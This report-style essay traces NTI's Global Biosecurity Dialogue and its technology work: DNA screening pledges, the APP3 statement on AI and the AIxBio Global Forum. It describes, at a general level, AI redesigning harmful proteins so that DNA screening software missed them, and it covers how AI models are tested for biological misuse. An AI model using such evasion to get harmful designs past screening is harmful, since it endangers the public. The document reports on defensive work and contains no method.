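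Laboratories have grown faster than the safeguards around them. The share of countries with a nationwide system for transporting specimens rose from 19% in 2021 to 56%, and more samples are moving between more laboratories. Most governments still have no central record of which facilities hold dangerous pathogens, although the number that keep track rose from one in 2019 to eight.

The index relies on public documents, so a country gets no credit for precautions it does not publish. The index is also not independent of NTI. NTI's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* names NTI as one of the index's four leaders, alongside the Brown University Pandemic Center, where Cameron is now a senior adviser. The low scores do not make NTI's work in Africa look successful, but they can help NTI campaign for biosecurity funding.

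### How much credit belongs to the dialogue

NTI writes on its current project page that its workshops and strategy work with Africa CDC "formed the basis of" the African initiative. The organisers made a more modest claim in a journal article, *Accelerating Action in Global Health Security* (Brizee, Budeski and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that the dialogue had contributed to the initiative and to new national actions, and they offered the dialogue as a model for the GHSA's other action packages. Because they were writing in the year of the launch, before Africa CDC had a five-year plan, they could show that new work had begun after the dialogue met, but it was too early to show results.

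Other organizations also have a claim to credit for the initiative. Kebede and James, in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, call the Global Partnership's African program a driving force behind it. Yenew Kebede works at Africa CDC, and Wilmot James was a contact for NTI on one of the 2021 pledges and co-wrote the 2019 article. ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025) says that support from Canada, the World Bank and African Union member states made the initiative possible, and lists NTI further down, among the partners that supported the five-year plan. These accounts are compatible if the dialogue, which Canada also funded, helped to start the initiative and money from others kept it going.

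The pledges were voluntary, and Africa CDC, which opened in January 2017 with a mandate to strengthen public health institutions, might have taken up biosecurity without the Dialogue. Its five-year plan gives countries' poor scores as the reason for the initiative and names NTI as one of five partners. NTI's case for the Dialogue, set out in its 2018 slides, was that countries were still not acting together even though the scores, the GHSA and the Global Partnership already existed, so somebody had to get them to make promises.

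The timing supports NTI on this. The African Union, the host organisation, said in its release that discussions about an African initiative began after the London meeting. That can't show what Africa CDC would have done without the meeting, but it makes it likely that the dialogue at least brought the work forward.

The dialogue had a more visible effect in Africa than in Southeast Asia or Latin America. ASEAN made its promise at the same Bali event as Africa CDC, and Latin American participants pledged a regional network in 2021, but NTI has not reported a program comparable to Africa's in either region. Africa had an agency with a mandate for the whole continent, staff willing to take on the work, and several donors prepared to pay for part of it.

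## How did emerging technology and AI enter the agenda?

New technology was one of the dialogue's three themes from the first meeting, though most of the early promises concerned laboratories, laws and training. NTI took up AI outside the dialogue, first in a biotechnology project and then in a separate forum, which now comes first on NTI's biosecurity page.

### The first plans for emerging risks

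In August 2018, NTI listed four activities for the workstream on emerging biological risks. Participants would develop common indicators for how countries and regions identify and reduce new risks. They would hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a fictional crisis, to find the most urgent dangers and ways to guard against them. They would also work with emerging biotechnology companies on new ways to govern dual-use research, which could help or harm people, and analyse how disinformation campaigns affect biosecurity.

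NTI wanted regions to agree on which new risks were most urgent, and then to add those risks to the tools countries already used, including national action plans. The dialogue could then have handled technology in its usual way, with governments reporting on the risks in their plans and donors funding work on them.

Only part of the plan appears in the public record. None of the pledges, steps and areas of work that NTI published from 2021 to 2023 deals with disinformation, though NTI warned after the Cape Town meeting that disinformation was "rampant". Participants did propose indicators in those years, but for financing and for biosecurity in general.

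### Munich and Sydney

At the 2019 Munich Security Conference, NTI and several partners held a tabletop exercise that took senior leaders through a deliberate biological event. *Bridging Health and Security Sectors to Address High-Consequence Biological Risks* (Nalabandian and Nelson, 2019) reports three priorities from Munich and a later event at the World Health Assembly. Two were to secure money before an outbreak starts and to create a permanent United Nations post for coordinating the response to a deliberate or catastrophic event.

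The third was technology. Scientific advances were making dangerous agents cheaper and technically easier to produce, so Nalabandian and Nelson suggested that research funders and investors spend part of their money on identifying and reducing the risks of new research. The exercise fits the workstream's plan, but Nalabandian, Nelson and NTI don't connect it to the dialogue.

At the Addis Ababa meeting that May, participants proposed, among other things, building the capacity to identify and reduce emerging risks, including those from technology (Severance 2019). In June, at a global health security conference in Sydney, NTI sponsored a workshop on such risks in Africa, with experts from Africa, Southeast Asia and North America. John Nkengasong of Africa CDC gave the keynote. NTI also lists him as a member of NTI | bio's advisory group, so Africa CDC, the agency that did most with the dialogue,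 had a personal tie to NTI, its organiser. Hayley Severance presented the dialogue in a separate session on the role of civil society.

### BIRRI and the technology pledges

In 2018, the year the dialogue began, NTI also started the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI) to get companies, scientists, funders and publishers to help manage the risks of biotechnology as more people became able to read, write and edit DNA. Jake Jordan, who had worked on emerging technology for the US defence research agency DARPA, helped to start and lead it, according to NTI's 2026 interview with him.

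By April 2019, BIRRI had two working groups. NTI (2019) reports that one was developing an award or "seal of approval" to encourage good biosecurity practice, and the other was writing standards to help funders, investors and publishers spot risky research. That December, NTI presented the dialogue and BIRRI at separate events, two days apart, during a Geneva meeting of the countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The first event covered the dialogue and regional efforts such as Africa CDC's. The second covered risks from technology, and its speakers discussed BIRRI's projects.

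The two came together in the February 2021 dialogue. Participants made three pledges on emerging risks, and NTI was a party to all of them:

- **DNA screening.** NTI and the World Economic Forum promised to develop the technical requirements for a common system for screening DNA orders, which companies around the world could afford.
- **A seal of approval.** Africa CDC and iGEM, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology, would help BIRRI test the idea in pilot programs.
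- **Dual-use research.** BIRRI and a Stanford University group would work with iGEM and biosafety associations in Morocco and Pakistan on case studies of how organisations manage dual-use risks.

The pledge on DNA screening has the clearest result. By mid-2023, DNA companies could check orders with a software tool called the Common Mechanism, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation, now distributes. NTI had pledged only technical requirements, so it delivered more than it promised. But the 2021 document already cited a published framework for secure DNA synthesis, so the work had started before the pledge.

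The other two pledges are harder to trace. In 2019 the seal was for researchers and practitioners who met biosecurity standards, but by June 2023 BIRRI was piloting a seal for DNA companies. The dual-use work seems to have continued as the Visibility Initiative for Responsible Science, which the Stanford group co-led. NTI reports that participants discussed all three efforts at BIRRI's annual meeting in 2023.

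BIRRI therefore supplied most of the technical work behind the dialogue's technology pledges, and the dialogue brought that work to officials' attention. Daniel Feakes, who headed the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, suggested raising DNA screening at the treaty's next review conference and perhaps including a passage supporting it in the final declaration.

### AI is missing from the dialogue's public record

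Participants in the September 2021 progress review discussed new tools and frameworks for reducing biotechnology risks. In Cape Town in November 2022, participants discussed the risks of new technology in depth. NTI reports that this discussion highlighted a need for governments and companies to work together on incentives for safer practice.

Those incentives became one of five areas of work for 2023. According to NTI, the other four were advocacy, regional collaboration, transparent biosecurity systems with clear performance indicators, and the next generation of biosecurity leaders. Technology had become more prominent, but the older concerns remained on the agenda.

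NTI does not mention AI in its public summaries of any of the seven gatherings from 2018 to 2023, in the August 2018 slides, or in the fuller February 2021 document, which records participants' comments as well as their pledges. There appears to be no equally full public document for Cape Town, so participants may have discussed AI there without NTI reporting it.

Timing probably explains much of this, because the public record of the dialogue stops just before NTI's work on AI becomes visible. The last recorded dialogue event ended on 7 March 2023. BIRRI's annual meeting began in Cambridge, England, on 31 May, and participants discussed how to safeguard AI-enabled biodesign tools, which help scientists design proteins and other biological components.

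### APP3's statement on AI

The dialogue's work on technology may still have influenced an official statement on AI. In Bali in 2018, NTI described the dialogue's three workstreams as themes "for APP3 to carry forward". APP3's 2023 workplan included an objective to raise awareness of risks from emerging technologies and "incentivize actions to reduce" them, which is very close to the wording of the Cape Town area of work. GHSA lists two NTI staff members, Jacob Eckles and Gabby Essix, as APP3's coordinators that year. Eckles had been a contact for one of the dialogue's 2021 pledges.

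In June 2024, APP3's Emerging Biological Risks Working Group, which shares its name with the dialogue's workstream, issued a statement on AI and emerging technologies. In the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the group acknowledged that AI and synthetic biology speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and warned that the two together could also cause significant harm. It made five commitments:

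1. Support the WHO's guidance on responsible life science and the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct.
2. Renew APP3's call for countries to write standard guidance on screening DNA orders.
3. Support recommendations from NTI's report on AI and the life sciences, and from other organisations' reports.
4. Encourage work on AI across sectors, including through the Biological Weapons Convention, INTERPOL and the Global Partnership.
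5. Promote other international efforts on AI's benefits and risks, such as summits and global forums.

In its third and most specific point, APP3 endorsed NTI's proposals for an international "AI-Bio Forum", faster-moving national rules, wider use of promising safeguards and research into new ones. It also backed stronger controls at the point where a digital design becomes a physical organism or molecule, and the use of AI to prepare for pandemics. The statement sets no deadlines and assigns none of these tasks to a particular country.

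APP3's statement cites NTI's report, so NTI clearly influenced it. The dialogue's influence is an inference from the shared wording, the shared staff and the plan announced in Bali. The statement does not mention the dialogue, and NTI staff could have brought the ideas to APP3 without it. APP3 was also not a wholly independent judge of NTI's proposals, because NTI staff had helped to coordinate the group. It endorsed NTI's recommendation for a forum, which NTI then set up.

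### The AIxBio Global Forum

At an earlier meeting on AI-enabled biology, participants supported the idea of the forum and, in response to an NTI white paper, recommended ways to structure and run it. NTI convened the first full meeting in 2024, with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers.

The forum aims for a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks from AI, practical tools to reduce them, and national and global rules. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* puts the membership at more than 25 and names 19 people who wanted to highlight their participation. They come from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience, the research organisation RAND and Tianjin University. NTI says policymakers belong to the forum, but none of the 19 is listed under a government ministry.

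Three of the forum's named members had been contacts for the dialogue's 2021 technology pledges. Andrew Hebbeler and Nicole Wheeler had worked on DNA screening for NTI, and Piers Millett, then at iGEM, was a contact for the other two pledges. This overlap doesn't make the forum a continuation of the dialogue.

Much of the forum's work happens in technical working groups. The first two met in September and October 2024 and together drew more than 50 experts. The group on biodesign tools discussed how to record information about a design, which might help a DNA company judge what a customer intends. Its members also wanted screening that could recognise a harmful protein from its structure or predicted function, because existing methods look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. According to NTI, the other group, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, wanted standard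 ways to test AI models, including tests by third parties.

Better screening matters because AI can undermine the kind of check that NTI had promoted through the dialogue. Researchers showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. NTI reports that, after a joint effort to fix it, the software caught an average of 72% of the redesigned proteins and 97% of those judged most likely to still work.

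NTI has since proposed a framework for managed access to biological AI models, under which developers would control who can use a tool and on what terms. It has also worked with the company Lattice Automation to build a prototype that attaches a signed record to a DNA or protein sequence, showing how someone generated or changed it. NTI states on its biosecurity page that under 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse.

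In 2025 the forum appealed to governments and funders. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* says that AI could help develop new vaccines and detect outbreaks faster, but could also be misused. More than 35 experts supported the statement. According to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, they wanted funders to consider biosecurity when deciding which AI models to fund, and governments to encourage good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI (2025) lists the signatories' affiliations "for identification only", so their support did not commit their employers. NTI also presented the statement to diplomats in Geneva, at a side event during a working group meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

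### Comparing tests of AI models

The forum's newest group deals with a narrower problem, the inconsistent results of AI safety tests. AI developers increasingly test whether their models could help someone misuse biology, and use the results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access. But two organisations can get different results from the same model if, for example, one sets its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". Testers do not always report the setting.

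In summer 2026, NTI and Concordia AI launched a group to make such results easier to compare, with technical input from the research organisation SecureBio. NTI says the group's members will come from American, British, Chinese and EU organisations that design or run such tests.

The group also wants to clarify what each kind of test can show. If a model refuses dangerous requests, its safeguards worked under those conditions, but the model may still have the underlying knowledge. A high score on a knowledge test may be weak evidence of risk if an attacker would still lack materials, practical skill or a laboratory. To find out whether AI makes people more capable, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), none of these tests directly measures biological risk.

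The first products will include a research agenda, a classification of tests and a standard template for reporting results. Participants will also each use the same finding to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, and examine why their answers differ. They may use only information that is already lawfully public, and they may not share laboratory instructions or ways around safeguards. The group will not test or certify individual models. NTI does not publish the list of members, so outsiders will be able to judge the group's publications without knowing which organisations took part.

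### How the forum differs from the dialogue

| | Global Biosecurity Dialogue | AIxBio Global Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First met | June 2018 | 2024 |
| Who takes part | Officials from ministries and regional bodies, with outside experts | AI developers, biosecurity and AI safety experts, bioscience researchers and policymakers |
| Size | About 50 to more than 170 people at a full meeting | More than 25 members, with more experts in the working groups |
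| Subject | Policy, national capability and emerging biological risks | Biological risks from AI |
| Main products | Voluntary pledges and proposed actions | Technical proposals, horizon scans and recommendations |
| Latest public activity | March 2023 | Summer 2026 |

The difference in membership suggests why NTI wanted a separate forum. A health or agriculture ministry can change how a national laboratory stores its samples, but it usually doesn't control an AI model, which a company or university may have built in another country. NTI therefore needed to include developers. The forum also needs more technical detail than most of the dialogue's participants could use.

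NTI's diplomatic work has included AI. In January 2025, the US and Chinese experts in its Track II dialogue discussed AI safeguards. BIRRI has also continued alongside the forum. At its 2025 meeting in Amsterdam, participants discussed AI, DNA screening and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules (NTI, 2025).

Jake Jordan, who returned in March 2026 to lead NTI | bio, traces the AI work to BIRRI. In NTI's September 2026 retrospective on technology governance, he credits BIRRI with a compact among research funders, commitments from scientific publishers to screen risky findings, and the Common Mechanism. He describes the AIxBio Global Forum as "applying the same approach" to new technology.
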